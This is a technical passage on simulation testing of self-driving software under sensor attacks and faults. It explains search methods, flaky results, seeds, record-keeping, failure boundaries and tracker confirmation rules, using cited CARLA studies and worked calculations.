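*Simulated annealing* runs a setting, changes one or more parameters slightly, and runs the new setting. If *r* falls, the search continues from the new setting. If *r* rises by Δ, the search still moves there with probability e^(−Δ/*T*), where *T*, called the temperature, decreases during the search. A step that raises *r* by 0.6 has a 55% chance of being accepted at *T* = 1 and a 0.25% chance at *T* = 0.1. Accepting more of these increases early on allows the search to leave a shallow dip in *r* and look for a deeper one.

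*Bayesian optimisation* builds a statistical model of the score as it goes:

1. The program runs a few settings spread across the space. Awasthi and colleagues used five per parameter.
2. It fits a model that predicts the score of every untried setting and gives an uncertainty for each prediction.
3. A formula called the *acquisition function* uses both numbers to choose the next setting.
4. The program runs that setting, adds the result to the data and returns to step 2.

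The usual model is a *Gaussian process*, which assumes that similar settings have similar scores. A common choice for the correlation between the scores of two settings is

*ρ* = exp( −½ Σ (Δ*x*ᵢ/*ℓ*ᵢ)² )

where Δ*x*ᵢ is the difference in parameter *i* and *ℓ*ᵢ is a length scale, estimated from the data, that expresses how quickly the score changes with that parameter. Suppose the only run so far scored *y* above the average. For a setting one length scale away, *ρ* is 0.61, so the model predicts 0.61*y* above average, and 63% of the original variance remains. Three length scales away, *ρ* is 0.01 and the run is almost no help. With more runs the model combines them in the same spirit, giving the most weight to those nearby.

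The acquisition function has to balance promising settings against unfamiliar ones. In an invented example, the lowest *r* so far is 0.4. The model predicts 0.5 for setting A with a standard deviation of 0.2, and 1.5 for setting B with a standard deviation of 1.5. A has a 31% chance of going below 0.4 and B has a 23% chance, so a rule called *probability of improvement* picks A. But a score below zero is a failure, and B has a 16% chance of that while A has less than 1%, so a tester looking for failures would rather run B. Another rule, *Thompson sampling*, draws one random version of the score from the model and runs the setting where that version is lowest, so it also tests uncertain regions.

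### Flat and misleading scores

If the score is only "Crash" or "Safe", every setting tried scores the same until the first crash. Until then, simulated annealing accepts every step, because Δ is always zero, and becomes a random walk. Bayesian optimisation can choose runs only by uncertainty, so it spreads them across the space, much as a Halton sequence would with less computation.

Attacks can produce flat regions even with a continuous score. A jammer too weak to remove any detection leaves *r* unchanged from the control run, and once a jammer removes every detection, making it stronger has no further effect on *r*. A search that starts among the weak jammers therefore has no information about which direction to move. In these regions, the tester could instead score a quantity from before the detection stage, such as the radar's signal-to-interference ratio, which changes even when the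 detections don't.

A misleading score is worse than a flat one because it directs the search away from failures. Awasthi and colleagues scored runs by how far the car moved sideways and counted 3.5 metres as a failure. When the planning software found no path, there was no drive to measure, so the recorded value was the starting position of 1.75 metres, and a complete failure scored like an uneventful drive. When the search used this score and chose runs by probability of improvement, it missed one of the two failure groups in five of ten attempts, each limited to 150 runs. The researchers report no such misses with Thompson sampling. In the six-parameter version, one search needed 472 runs to find the smaller group, and results improved when the program alternated between the sideways score and the status of the planning software.

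They conclude that Bayesian optimisation is one to two orders of magnitude more efficient than the grid, but that estimate seems too high. The Bayesian searches could stop once they had found a failure in each group, while the grid ran to the end. A program that ran the 1,331 settings in random order would reach each group after about 25 runs on average, and would miss the smaller group in 150 runs less than 0.2% of the time. In the six-parameter grid, it would reach the smaller group after about 27 runs. Most of the saving probably comes from stopping early, and a comparison with random sampling would have shown whether it does.

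### Comparisons at an equal budget

The Sim-ATAV work, which cites the 90% figure, combines a covering array with *falsification*, a search for parameter values that lead to a violation of a formal requirement. Its 13 discrete parameters are seven colours for the vehicles and the jaywalking pedestrian's clothes, the models of the five vehicles, and whether there is fog. Its three continuous parameters are two starting positions and the pedestrian's speed. With four values for each continuous parameter, there are 31.25 billion combinations, but 47 tests cover all 2,562 pairs of values.

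The researchers gave each of three methods 20 trials of 200 simulations. One sampled everything at random. The other two used 47 simulations on the array, then used the remaining 153 to vary the continuous parameters of the most promising tests, one at random and the other by simulated annealing. The array with annealing did best and pure random sampling did worst. Ordinary crashes were easy to find with such a simple controller, so the methods instead looked for runs with *r* close to zero, in which the car barely hit or barely missed something. The results are therefore good evidence that the array with annealing helps to find the edge of a failure region, but rather weak evidence that it helps to find rare failures.

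*ANTI-CARLA* (Ramakrishna, Luo and colleagues, 2022) tested a camera-based driving network in two of the CARLA simulator's towns, with 100 tests per method in each. Its neighbourhood search samples at random until a test scores badly, then tries similar settings. This search found failures in 27% and 21% of tests, compared with 17% and 13% for random sampling. It also took longer, so it found about 60% more failures per test but about 30% more per hour of computing. The tool is also meant to cover sensor faults such as a blocked camera, but the reported tests varied only cloud, rain, time of day and traffic.

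Counts like these favour searches that try settings next to a known failure, because such searches find more failures, many of them nearly identical. In the *Paracosm* experiment, the researchers replaced the last 15 of the 100 runs with annealing steps around the five fastest collisions. The number of failures after Halton sampling doubled from 10 to 20, and the fastest collision rose from 11.3 to 11.9 metres per second. This approach helps a tester find the worst collision, but is much less useful for learning how many kinds of collision there are.

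The baseline needs as much care as the new method. Giamattei, Biagiola and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for Online Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, repeated a study in which a search based on reinforcement learning, a form of trial-and-error learning, had beaten random testing. It steered another vehicle and a pedestrian and changed the weather during the drive. Each method had four hours per attempt and 20 attempts on each of three roads. A setting in the published code determined whether the simulator's collision sensors counted, and its default left them off for random testing, so many collisions went unrecorded. With the sensors on, the two methods were practically equal:

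| Average violations found | Learning search | Random, sensors on | Random, sensors off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight road | 6.15 | 6.20 | 1.70 |
| Left turn | 16.35 | 15.35 | 5.50 |
| Right turn | 5.45 | 5.30 | 1.10 |

Giamattei and colleagues suspected that pursuing six kinds of violation at once gave the search useless or contradictory feedback. Their new version had a single goal and used a neural network instead of a table of values, and it did beat random testing.

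More recently, *SimFusion* (Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues, 2026) compared four methods in three driving scenarios without attacks, giving each method equal time and six attempts. All four used the same evolutionary search, which keeps a set of settings, recombines the most dangerous ones and changes them slightly, but they evaluated the settings differently. One used a detailed simulator, another used a fast, simplified one, and a third used the detailed simulator with a statistical prediction of the score. The fourth used both simulators. It first estimated whether they would agree on the outcome, and used the fast one only if they probably would.

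| Average confirmed failures | Fast only | Detailed only | With predicted scores | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency braking | 17 | 76 | 164 | 247 |
| Another car cuts in | 0 | 129 | 88 | 177 |
| Motorway lane change | 6 | 16 | 37 | 44 |

The fast simulator completed the most tests in two of the three scenarios but found the fewest confirmed failures in all three. In the cut-in scenario, it ran roughly 600 tests per attempt, and the detailed simulator confirmed no failures from them. In the emergency-braking and cut-in scenarios, the fast simulator used the true positions of obstacles instead of sensor data, so testers could include a sensor attack only by changing the object list. Searching the object list first to save time is therefore likely to miss some failures. Even the mixed method missed some. When the researchers took a sample of tests that had been run only in the fast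 simulator and had passed, and reran them in the detailed one, 20% failed in the braking scenario and 16% on the motorway.

The table also leaves out preparation time. For the emergency-braking software, collecting the data needed to predict agreement took 7.4 hours, and each search lasted three hours. Spreading the 7.4 hours over six searches raises the time per failure from 44 to 62 seconds. With a single search, the time per failure would be about 152 seconds, slightly more than the 142 seconds with the detailed simulator alone.

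Sorokin and colleagues also grouped similar failures. In the braking scenario, the method with predicted scores found more than twice as many failures as the detailed simulator alone, but it reached only 11% of the groups, compared with 60% for the detailed simulator and 94% for the mixed method. The comparison did not include a purely random search, which would have been useful because Sorokin (2024) had found that the same kind of evolutionary search covered the region of failing inputs no better than random testing did. Changes that encouraged variety roughly halved the gap.

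None of these comparisons varied a sensor attack. The closest is perhaps *D4+* (2025), where the attack consists of another vehicle's manoeuvres. It uses Bayesian optimisation and the *cross-entropy method*, which samples settings from a probability distribution and repeatedly shifts it towards those that scored worst for the car. Sensor attacks may be harder to search because of their flat regions, or easier because they often have only a few parameters. Until someone measures this, a tester should give random sampling the same budget as any more sophisticated method and check that the sophisticated method performs better.

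### Choosing by purpose

To map the failure region, the tester should run a full grid for two or three parameters, and a Halton sequence or random sample for more. Adaptive search is a poor choice here because it concentrates its runs near the failures it has already found and leaves the rest of the map empty.

In screening, the tester has many parameters and wants to know which combinations deserve attention. *Comparing two systematic approaches for testing automated driving* distinguishes combinatorial testing, which identifies harmful interactions among values chosen beforehand, from search, which finds the harmful values themselves. A covering array suits identifying interactions, with control runs and any suspicious settings added by hand. For the invented car, the array of 150 tests would take about 75 minutes per scenario at 30 seconds per run.

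To find the worst case, the tester can start an adaptive search from the most dangerous tests in that array. The search needs a score that keeps changing while the car is still safe, and several starting points, because a single search may converge on the first failure it finds. The worst result of many noisy runs is also partly luck, so the tester needs to rerun the setting behind it with new seeds before relying on the number.

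## Running the sweep

A program can run the chosen settings for days without supervision, so a mistake in the set-up can spoil thousands of runs before anyone notices. A sensible order of work is:

1. Fix the version of every program involved, and update nothing until the sweep ends.
2. Run the controls in every scenario.
3. Set aside scenarios in which the car often fails without an attack, and report them separately.
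4. Run the remaining settings with several seeds each, in random order, so that a gradual change in the computer doesn't affect only the end of the list.
5. Record every run, including those that break off early.
6. Rerun the failures.

Versions need care because the programs depend on one another. *PCLA* (Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Kim and Tonella, 2025) reports that the CARLA simulator had reached version 0.9.15 while the CARLA Leaderboard, a public competition for driving software, still relied on 0.9.10. The name of the driving software isn't enough to identify what was tested either. The PCLA package contains nine driving systems in 17 versions that differ in training seed, and two such versions may react differently to the same glare.

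### Control runs

Piazzesi, Hong and Ceccarelli (2022), in *Attacks and Faults Injection in Self-Driving Agents on the Carla Simulator*, tested Learning by Cheating, a neural network that turns images from one camera into a path for the car. The network drove four routes, 30 times each. A run failed if the car hit something or exceeded the time limit, which was the time needed to drive the route at an average of 10 km/h. Without any attack, the car completed 96 of the 120 runs, hit something in 19 and ran out of time in five.

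The researchers then repeated the 120 runs with each of four attacks on the camera image. Spatial Transformation shifts and rotates the image, while the other three change its pixels in ways calculated to mislead the network. (An attacker would have to alter the images inside the car, which the researchers consider very difficult at present.)

| Runs completed | No attack | Spatial Transformation | HopSkipJump | NewtonFool | Basic Iterative Method |
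|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Town 1, one turn | 27 | 28 | 27 | 13 | 0 |
| Town 2, one turn | 26 | 26 | 15 | 7 | 0 |
| Town 1, several turns | 28 | 26 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| Town 2, several turns | 15 | 17 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Total of 120 | 96 | 97 | 62 | 20 | 0 |

The car had 18 collisions under the Spatial Transformation attack and 19 in the control runs without it. The controls are needed because the 18 collisions alone could suggest that the attack caused them.

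A tester might report the last route separately, because the car failed half of its control runs there. On the other three routes, it completed 81 of 90 runs without an attack and 58 of 90 under HopSkipJump. Before seeing any attack results, the tester should decide how many failed control runs disqualify a scenario. Otherwise they may be tempted to drop scenarios with inconvenient results.

Piazzesi and colleagues also corrupted the network's neurons and weights, using six fault settings and five runs per route. The car completed 41 of these 120 runs. The route names in the fault results don't match those in the control results, so a reader can't tell how many runs the car would have completed without the faults.

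### Why the same setting can end differently

Two runs of one setting with the same seed often differ, even though they should be identical. One cause is timing in *asynchronous* mode, where the simulator keeps moving the car while the driving software is still working on the last image. If the software takes 80 milliseconds in one run and 130 in the next because the processor is busy, the brake command arrives 50 milliseconds later. At 25 km/h, the car travels 35 centimetres in that time.

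In *synchronous* mode, the simulator computes one step, sends out the sensor data and waits for the driving software's command before computing the next. With steps of a fixed length, the software's speed no longer affects the drive. This is the right mode for most sweeps, but it removes delays that a real car would have, so an attack that slows perception would have no effect. To test such an attack, the tester must delay the results by a set number of steps.

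Repeated runs still vary somewhat with synchronous steps. In *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification*, Chance, Ghobrial and colleagues (2021) ran six short scenes 1,000 times each in CARLA 0.9.6, with synchronous steps of 0.05 seconds. Simple controllers moved the vehicles along fixed paths, so no perception software could add variation. The researchers also ran other programs alongside the simulator to load the processor and graphics card by up to 95%. They measured the standard deviation of each vehicle's and pedestrian's position across the repeats and reported the largest value.

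| Scene | All results | Before any collision, at 75% load or less |
|---|---|---|
| Two vehicles, no collision | 3 cm | 0.7 cm |
| Two vehicles collide | 31 cm | 0.98 cm |
| Two vehicles and a pedestrian, no collision | 7 cm | 0.05 cm |
| A vehicle hits a pedestrian | 59 cm | almost 0 |
| Two pedestrians (two scenes) | almost 0 | almost 0 |

Load probably has this effect because a game engine does many tasks in parallel, and a busy computer may finish them in a different order. Chance and colleagues accept a deviation of up to 1 centimetre and suggest ending each run at the first collision. Their 75% limit comes from one computer and an old version of the simulator, so a tester should measure it again.

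A few repeats can't prove that a simulator is consistent. In an earlier trial by the same researchers, 997 of 1,000 runs agreed almost perfectly, but three were off by more than about 10 centimetres. Ten repeats would have had only a 3% chance of including any of them.

Neural networks can also make results vary between runs. Computers round their results, so the order in which they add numbers can change the last digit. In Python, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A graphics card adds many numbers in parallel, and the order may change from run to run. If a detector reports objects that score above 0.5, it might report a pedestrian who scores 0.5000001 in one run and miss the same pedestrian at 0.4999999 in the next, which can delay braking.

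Some randomness is deliberate. The traffic, the sensor noise and the attack model may each have a random generator, and the tester has to seed them all. The system under test may have one too. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) describes lift-control software that uses a randomised search to assign lifts, so its decisions can vary between repeats even though the simulator is deterministic.

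### How often results change

A test is *flaky* if it sometimes passes and sometimes fails when nothing has changed. In *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, Amini, Naseri and Nejati (2023) call this "hard flakiness", and they call it "soft flakiness" when a test's score varies between repeats. They ran randomly generated tests on five set-ups, three using the CARLA simulator and two using BeamNG.

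Depending on the set-up, 4% to 68% of tests varied notably in score between runs, and 1% to 74% switched between pass and fail. The second range goes higher, presumably because a small change in score can move a test across the pass mark. In one CARLA run, the car left the road, entered a car park and hit a building, but another run of the same test was uneventful. The set-up that tested only lane keeping was the most consistent, and CARLA gave more consistent results than BeamNG.

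The problem also appears in newer software. *Empirically evaluating flaky tests for autonomous driving systems in simulated environments* (Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin, 2025) reported that 31.3% of benchmark scenarios in CARLA were potentially flaky. Their follow-up, *Simulation Nondeterminism and Its Impact on Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems*, used CARLA 0.9.15 and the driving network TransFuser++ on 220 short routes and reported a figure of 43.6%. "No collisions with other vehicles" was among the most affected requirements.

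In MetaDrive, a simpler simulator, only 3 of 1,000 scenarios were flaky in the follow-up. But the driving software there was a small three-layer network, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference comes from the simulator.

*Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) reports a much lower rate of flaky tests, 1% to 5% depending on the definition of failure. Its researchers discarded them, and few other remedies exist, according to *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025). In a sweep, discarding them would be a mistake because results change most easily between runs near the boundary between safe and unsafe settings, which is what the tester is looking for.

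It is better to give more runs to settings whose results vary when the same test is repeated. Amini and colleagues trained classifiers to recognise such flaky tests from a single run, with F1 scores (which combine missed cases and false alarms) of 82% to 96% on three set-ups. A tester could use a classifier like this to decide which settings to run again, but would first need enough repeated runs to train it.

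### Seeds and reruns

Repeating a run with the same seed shows how consistent the simulation is, while changing the seed shows how much the result depends on the traffic and the noise. Piazzesi and colleagues always used the same seed, so that vehicles and pedestrians started in the same places. Their 30 runs per route provide little evidence of how an attack would work in different traffic. Even with the seed fixed, half the control runs on the last route failed, though changes in the weather may explain part of this.

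Changing the noise alone can matter a great deal. In *Simulating the Effects of Sensor Failures on Autonomous Vehicles for Safety Evaluation* (2025), researchers injected sensor faults while the driving software Autoware drove a van through a town in CARLA 0.9.15. In each run, they either cut off one of five signals (lidar, satellite position, and the motion sensor's gyroscope, accelerometer and orientation readings) or made it very noisy, starting at one of five points on the route. This made 5 × 2 × 5 = 50 runs.

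All 25 control runs, which had ordinary sensor noise, and 35 of the 50 fault runs ended without incident. Of the other 15 fault runs, eight ended in a collision, six in a timeout and one with the van out of its lane. The van crashed whenever it lost its lidar data, but stopped whenever the data became very noisy.

Gyroscope noise had more varied effects, so the researchers ran it five more times from each starting point. These 25 runs ended in 14 collisions, six timeouts and five lane departures. The original run from the third starting point had timed out, which the researchers classify as a safe failure, but the five repeats from that point ended in three collisions and two lane departures. The injected noise was random, so the variation may come from the fault model rather than the simulator. All 30 gyroscope-noise runs failed, so a single run was enough to show that the fault was harmful,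 but not enough to show how harmful it was.

Reruns help find causes. If a crash recurs with the same seed, the tester can record that run in full detail and trace the error from the sensor to the brakes. But a rerun should not replace the original result. If a setting causes a crash in half of all runs and the tester counts only crashes that a rerun confirms, the setting has a 25% chance of being counted as dangerous.

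The opposite rule, which counts a setting as dangerous if any seed fails, makes the result depend on the number of seeds. A setting that fails in 5% of runs has a 5% chance of being counted as dangerous with one seed and a 40% chance with ten. Amini and colleagues found considerably more failures when they kept the worst result of several repeats than when they ran each test once. The tester should therefore report how many of the planned seeds failed for each setting.

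### The cost of a sweep

The invented car has 266 settings when the tester varies one sensor at a time. Testing each setting in three scenarios, with ten seeds per scenario, takes 266 × 3 × 10 = 7,980 runs. At two minutes per run, each setting takes an hour, so one computer needs 266 hours, or about 11 days.

Ten of the settings have no attack, so the controls take ten hours. One of them is on the list twice, and the duplicate is worth keeping as a test of the simulator, because its 30 pairs of runs should end identically when they use the same seeds. If the controls rule out one scenario, skipping its attack runs saves 85 hours.

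Eight computers would reduce the 266 hours to about 33. Running eight simulators on one computer would save less time, and the extra load could make the results less consistent. The tester should repeat some control runs with as many simulators running as in the sweep.

Ending each run at the first collision, as Piazzesi and colleagues did, would save 40 hours if 30% of runs crashed halfway through. This loses little because positions after a collision are unreliable. Giving up on a setting after a few safe runs is riskier, because a setting that causes failures in 10% of runs has a 73% chance of causing none in the first three.

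An open-loop first pass can save more time. The tester records the sensor data during the control runs, applies each attack model to the recordings and runs only the perception software on the results. For glare, the recording has to contain the light before the camera sets its exposure. If each run takes ten seconds, the 7,680 attack runs take 21 hours, compared with 256 in full simulation. If half the settings have no effect on perception, leaving them out of the full simulation saves 128 hours.

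Leaving out a setting is safe if perception produces exactly the same output in every frame as in the recorded run, the software is deterministic, and the attack doesn't slow the software down. The planner would have received the same information and given the same commands, so the car would have followed the recorded path.

Small changes in the output are harder to dismiss because they can compound in a closed loop. A slightly late detection can leave the car closer to the jammer, where stronger jamming delays the next detection. Steering errors can build up in the same way. The first pass misses these effects because the car in the recording brakes on time regardless, and it never tests the planner or the brakes. The tester should therefore run a random sample of the omitted settings in the full simulation.

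### What to record

Another team should be able to repeat a run from its record alone.

| Part of the record | Contents |
|---|---|
| Software | versions of the simulator, driving software, graphics driver and operating system, and a checksum of the network's weights |
| Computer | processor, graphics card, load and number of simulators running |
| Time | synchronous or asynchronous mode, step length and time limit |
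| Scenario | map, route, weather, traffic and the pedestrian's movement |
| Setting | every sensor and attack value, with units and reference levels |
| Seeds | one for each random generator |
| Attack | code version, start and end times, and the data before and after the injection point |
| Result | reason the run ended, true positions and speeds, perception output, commands and robustness value |

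*Spatiotemporal-Aware Bit-Flip Injection on DNN-based Advanced Driver Assistance Systems (extended version)* (2026) states that its tests used Ubuntu 20.04, CARLA 0.9.11 and version 0.8.9 of OpenPilot, an open-source driver-assistance system. Each run had 6,000 steps of about 10 milliseconds each, for a total of about 60 seconds.

The results should cover more than collisions. Maleki, Farooqui and Sangchoolie built CarFASE, a tool that injects faults and attacks into driving software in the CARLA simulator, and used it to test OpenPilot. According to *Simulating the Effects of Sensor Failures on Autonomous Vehicles for Safety Evaluation*, brighter camera images made OpenPilot worse at keeping its lane. That summary doesn't give the number of runs, so the strength of the evidence is hard to judge. Still, a log of collisions alone could have missed the effect.

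### Errors that make a car look safe

If an attack never reaches the sensor data, the driving software gets a perfect score. In the Autoware campaign, the researchers left out the camera because it didn't work with the version of the software they used. If they had attacked the camera anyway, the software would have appeared immune to camera attacks.

They also compared the data immediately before and after the injection point. With injection switched off, the two had to be identical. When a fault silenced a sensor, its message rate had to drop to zero, and when a fault added noise, the variance had to rise by the chosen amount. A sweep can repeat these checks automatically in every run. For a jammer, the check should measure the jamming power at the radar rather than missing detections.

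A simulator that crashes halfway through a run reports no collision, so a program that records "safe" by default will count that run as a pass. Each record should instead start as "invalid" and change only when the run reaches a recognised end. The tester can repeat invalid runs with the same seed. But if the driving software crashes while the simulator keeps running, the system under test has failed, and repeating the run until it works would hide the failure.

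Timeouts are harder to classify. Piazzesi and colleagues counted them as failures, while the Autoware researchers put them in a separate category. If contact is the only failure criterion, a timeout counts as a pass, even if the car has stopped in a motorway lane or is still heading for a pedestrian. The time limit should be in simulated seconds, because a limit in real time would cut off more runs on a slower computer.

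## Reading the results

A sweep produces one record per run. If only two parameters varied, the records are easiest to read as a table of outcomes, like the one Shimizu and colleagues made for the distance and strength of their radar jammer.

### Finding the failure boundary

The table below is invented but has the same layout. It assumes that the car crashes whenever the jamming power at its radar exceeds a fixed level, and that this power falls with the square of the distance. The distances are those at the moment the pedestrian steps out.

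| Jammer strength | 10 m | 20 m | 30 m | 40 m | 50 m | 60 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 dB | Safe | Safe | Safe | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| 10 dB | Crash | Safe | Safe | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| 20 dB | Crash | Crash | Crash | Crash | Safe | Safe |
| 30 dB | Crash | Crash | Crash | Crash | Crash | Crash |
| 40 dB | Crash | Crash | Crash | Crash | Crash | Crash |

The *failure boundary* is the line between settings that cause a crash and those that don't. The table shows only which cells it runs between. At 10 dB it is somewhere between 10 and 20 metres, and at 20 dB between 40 and 50. In the other three rows it is outside the tested distances. At 0 dB it must be below 10 metres, if a jammer that weak can cause a crash at all, and at 30 and 40 dB it is beyond 60 metres. To narrow these ranges, the tester adds runs between neighbouring cells with different outcomes, and extends the list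 of distances where a whole row has the same outcome.

Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2024) refined their tables slightly differently in *Rigorous Simulation-based Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems*. They tested four open-source driving systems, without attacks, as the car merged, changed lanes or crossed a junction. They varied the distances to other vehicles from 0 to 320 metres in steps of 40, then used smaller steps wherever the car switched from waiting to going. They expected that extra room would never make a safe manoeuvre unsafe.

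The driving system Apollo did not behave like that. In one test, it had to join a main road from a standstill while another vehicle approached on that road. A second vehicle stood at least 90 metres beyond the merging point, leaving plenty of space ahead.

| Distance of the approaching vehicle from the merging point | Result |
|---|---|
| 80 and 85 m | Apollo waits, safely |
| 90 m | Apollo drives into the side of the approaching vehicle |
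| 95 m and more | Apollo merges safely |

The original runs, spaced 40 metres apart, included 80 and 120 metres, and both were safe. A program that added runs only between a "Crash" and a "Safe" result would have added none between these two. Li and colleagues found the crash because they looked for a change in the car's behaviour. In a jamming sweep, the equivalent would be to add runs wherever the car switches from braking early to braking late, even if it stops in time in both cases.

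More space ahead could also lead to a crash. With the approaching vehicle at 90 metres, Apollo merged safely when the second vehicle was 5 to 30 metres beyond the merging point, waited when it was 35 to 85 metres beyond, and crashed when it was farther away. The paper proposes testing only the tightest cases, on the assumption that a system that passes them will also pass the easier ones. Apollo violated that assumption, so a tester should check a few easy cases before using this shortcut.

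With more than two parameters, a table is hard to read, and a program can search for the boundary between safe and failing settings instead. *Efficient regime boundary detection in discontinuous simulation models* (2026) describes *level set estimation*, in which a Gaussian process predicts the score of each untried setting with a margin of error. Suppose a score below zero is a failure. A setting with a predicted score of 1.2 ± 0.8 counts as safe, one with −1.5 ± 0.8 counts as a failure, and one with 0.3 ± 0.8 is undecided, so the next run tests a setting like the third. Gaussian processes suit this task when the score is continuous, but they may misplace the boundary where the score jumps.

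If the only result is "Crash" or "Safe", the program can use 1 for a crash and 0 for a safe run. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) predicts a value *m* between them, with uncertainty *σ*, and runs the setting with the lowest value of

|*m* − 0.5| − *κσ*

where *κ* determines how much weight uncertainty gets. With *κ* = 2, a setting predicted at 0.45 ± 0.05 scores −0.05 and one predicted at 0.8 ± 0.3 scores −0.3. The program runs the second, because the model knows so little about it that the boundary could easily be there. A fixed share of the runs goes to random settings, in case there is another failure region elsewhere. In its simplest form, the method then draws a single convex shape around the failures. If there are two separate regions, this shape also includes the safe settings between them, so the paper suggests drawing one shape for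 each cluster.

Several cells marked "Crash" can come from a single fault in the car. All 17 crashes in the invented table have the same cause, and the eight that Apollo had with the approaching vehicle at 90 metres also seem to share one. *Dynasto* (2026), a tool that searches for dangerous encounters with another vehicle, can also produce many failures that are minor variations of one pattern. It records each failing run as a sequence of events, such as braking and accelerating, and groups the runs with similar sequences. For sensor attacks, the sequence could also include the first detection, the tracker's confirmation and the first brake command.

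### What the expected trend can show

Shimizu and colleagues found more crashes with stronger and nearer jammers, as they had expected, and concluded, "That proves the validity of the simulation." This claims too much, because a great many incorrect simulations would show the same trend. The check was still worth making, since the opposite trend would have given them good reason to look for a mistake.

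If a programmer had made the jamming in the invented table fall with the fourth power of distance, which is correct for a radar echo but not for a jammer, stronger and nearer jammers would still cause more crashes. However, the boundary would be in the wrong place, and its slope would reveal the error. Under the correct square law, a jammer with ten times the power (10 dB more) produces the same power at the radar from about 3.2 (√10) times the distance, compared with only 1.8 times under the fourth-power law.

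Even the coarse table is enough to distinguish these predictions. The boundary is between 10 and 20 metres at 10 dB and between 40 and 50 metres at 20 dB, so the ratio of the two distances must be between 2 and 5. That agrees with 3.2 and rules out both 1.8 and the factor of 10 that would result if the jamming fell in inverse proportion to distance. Checking a predicted number is therefore a much stronger test than checking only the direction of a change, and it needs no extra runs.

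The slope cannot reveal an error in the overall level, which can only be checked against an outside measurement. If a wrong constant made every jammer 10 dB too weak, each row of the table would move down one place and the slope would stay the same, but the boundary at each strength would be at less than a third of its correct distance.

Repeating the failures in other simulators helps rule out some simulator errors. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* calls a failure valid if it occurs in all three of its simulators, assuming that the driving software then caused it. This assumption is weaker for attacks, because a tester would probably copy the same attack model, including any mistakes in it, into all three simulators.

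### Adding the camera

In another experiment, Shimizu and colleagues placed the jammer at 30 metres and set it to 10 dBm (10 milliwatts), the same power as the car's own radar. The radar detected the pedestrian only when she was almost at the bumper, and the car hit her. When they merged the camera's and radar's detections into one list for the tracker, the car stopped safely in the same situation.

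They write that the comparison proves that merging the detections is effective. It does show that an undisturbed camera can make up for a jammed radar, at least at this setting. To show how far the failure boundary moved, they would have had to repeat the whole table with both sensors. The comparison also doesn't cover an attacker who interferes with both sensors.

Merging the lists also has a drawback that the experiment could not reveal. Any object that either sensor reports enters the merged list, including false ones. If the radar reported a false object in 2% of periods and the camera in 3%, independently, the merged list would contain at least one in 4.9% of periods. The tracker is meant to filter these out.

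### Two tracking rules

MathWorks' *Multi-Object Tracker*, the manual page for a MATLAB tracking component, describes a rule under which a new track starts as tentative and is confirmed if at least M detections match it during the first N updates. Shimizu and colleagues compared two rules of this kind under jamming. The 2-of-2 rule led to fewer crashes than the 9-of-12 rule but sometimes made the car brake too soon, which they describe as uncomfortable for the people inside.

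A small calculation shows why the shorter rule can be better under jamming. Suppose that the sensors detect the pedestrian with probability *p* in each period, independently of the other periods. The chance of confirming her within one window of N periods is the sum of

C(*N*, *k*) *p*ᵏ (1 − *p*)ᴺ⁻ᵏ

for *k* from *M* to *N*, where C(*N*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* periods out of *N*. For 2 of 2 this is just *p*². The table adds a third rule, 3 of 4, which the researchers did not test.

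| Chance of detection in each period | 2 of 2 | 3 of 4 | 9 of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | 31% | 7% |
| 70% | 49% | 65% | 49% |
| 90% | 81% | 95% | 97% |
| Fewest periods before confirmation | 2 | 3 | 9 |

When jamming removes half the detections, the shorter rule, 2 of 2, is more than three times as likely as the longer rule to confirm the pedestrian. When the sensors miss only one detection in ten, the longer rule does better because it allows up to three misses, while the shorter rule allows none. The two rules are about equally likely to confirm the pedestrian when the detection rate is 70%.

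This calculation makes the longer rule look better than it is, because it allows each rule one window and the windows differ in length. A tracker with the 2-of-2 rule can make several attempts in the time that the 9-of-12 rule takes for one. At 90% detection, the chance of at least two detections in a row somewhere in 12 periods is above 99.9%.

The longer rule also takes more time even when it succeeds. With an update every 0.05 seconds, as in the manual's example, 2 of 2 can confirm an object after 0.1 seconds and 9 of 12 after 0.45 seconds at the earliest. At 25 km/h, a car travels 2.4 metres in the extra 0.35 seconds. MathWorks' *Autonomous Emergency Braking with Sensor Fusion* simulates a child running out from behind parked vehicles. The software detects the child at 2.3 seconds and starts to brake at 2.4, and the car stops at 3.9 seconds with about 2.4 metres to spare. Another 0.35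 seconds of delay at 25 km/h would use up all of that distance, unless the car then braked harder.

Real jamming is unlikely to remove each detection independently of the others. Suppose that it repeatedly blinds the radar for six periods and then stops for six. The radar still detects the pedestrian half the time, but 2 of 2 will confirm her in every clear spell, while 9 of 12 never will, because no 12 periods in a row contain more than six detections. If the jamming blinded the radar in every other period, neither rule would ever confirm her. The sweep should therefore record the detections period by period, since the average rate alone isn't enough to predict what the tracker will do.

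It is also unclear which difference between the rules led to fewer crashes, because the researchers changed two things together. The required share of detections fell from 100% to 75%, and the window grew from two periods to 12. They had expected a longer window to make the tracker more vulnerable, and the difference in window length may well explain the result. Testing this would require comparing rules with the same share, such as 3 of 4 and 9 of 12. The 3 of 4 rule would have been worth adding anyway, because in the calculation above it is more likely than 2 of 2 to confirm the pedestrian at every detection rate in the table, and it needs only one more period to do so.

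### When parameters interact

Two parameters *interact* if the effect of one depends on the value of the other. For example, changing the tracking rule from 2 of 2 to 9 of 12 lowers the chance of confirmation by 18 percentage points when the detection rate is 50%, but raises it by 16 points when the rate is 90%. Averaging over both detection rates gives 53% for the shorter rule and 52% for the longer one, so a tester who looked only at the averages might conclude that the rule hardly matters.

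Printing a separate table for each value of the suspected parameter before averaging can reveal interactions, but crash tables can still hide them at the extremes. If the jammer is so strong that every run crashes, or so weak that none does, both tracking rules will score the same. The differences show up near the boundary between crashing and not crashing, so most of the repeated runs should go there.

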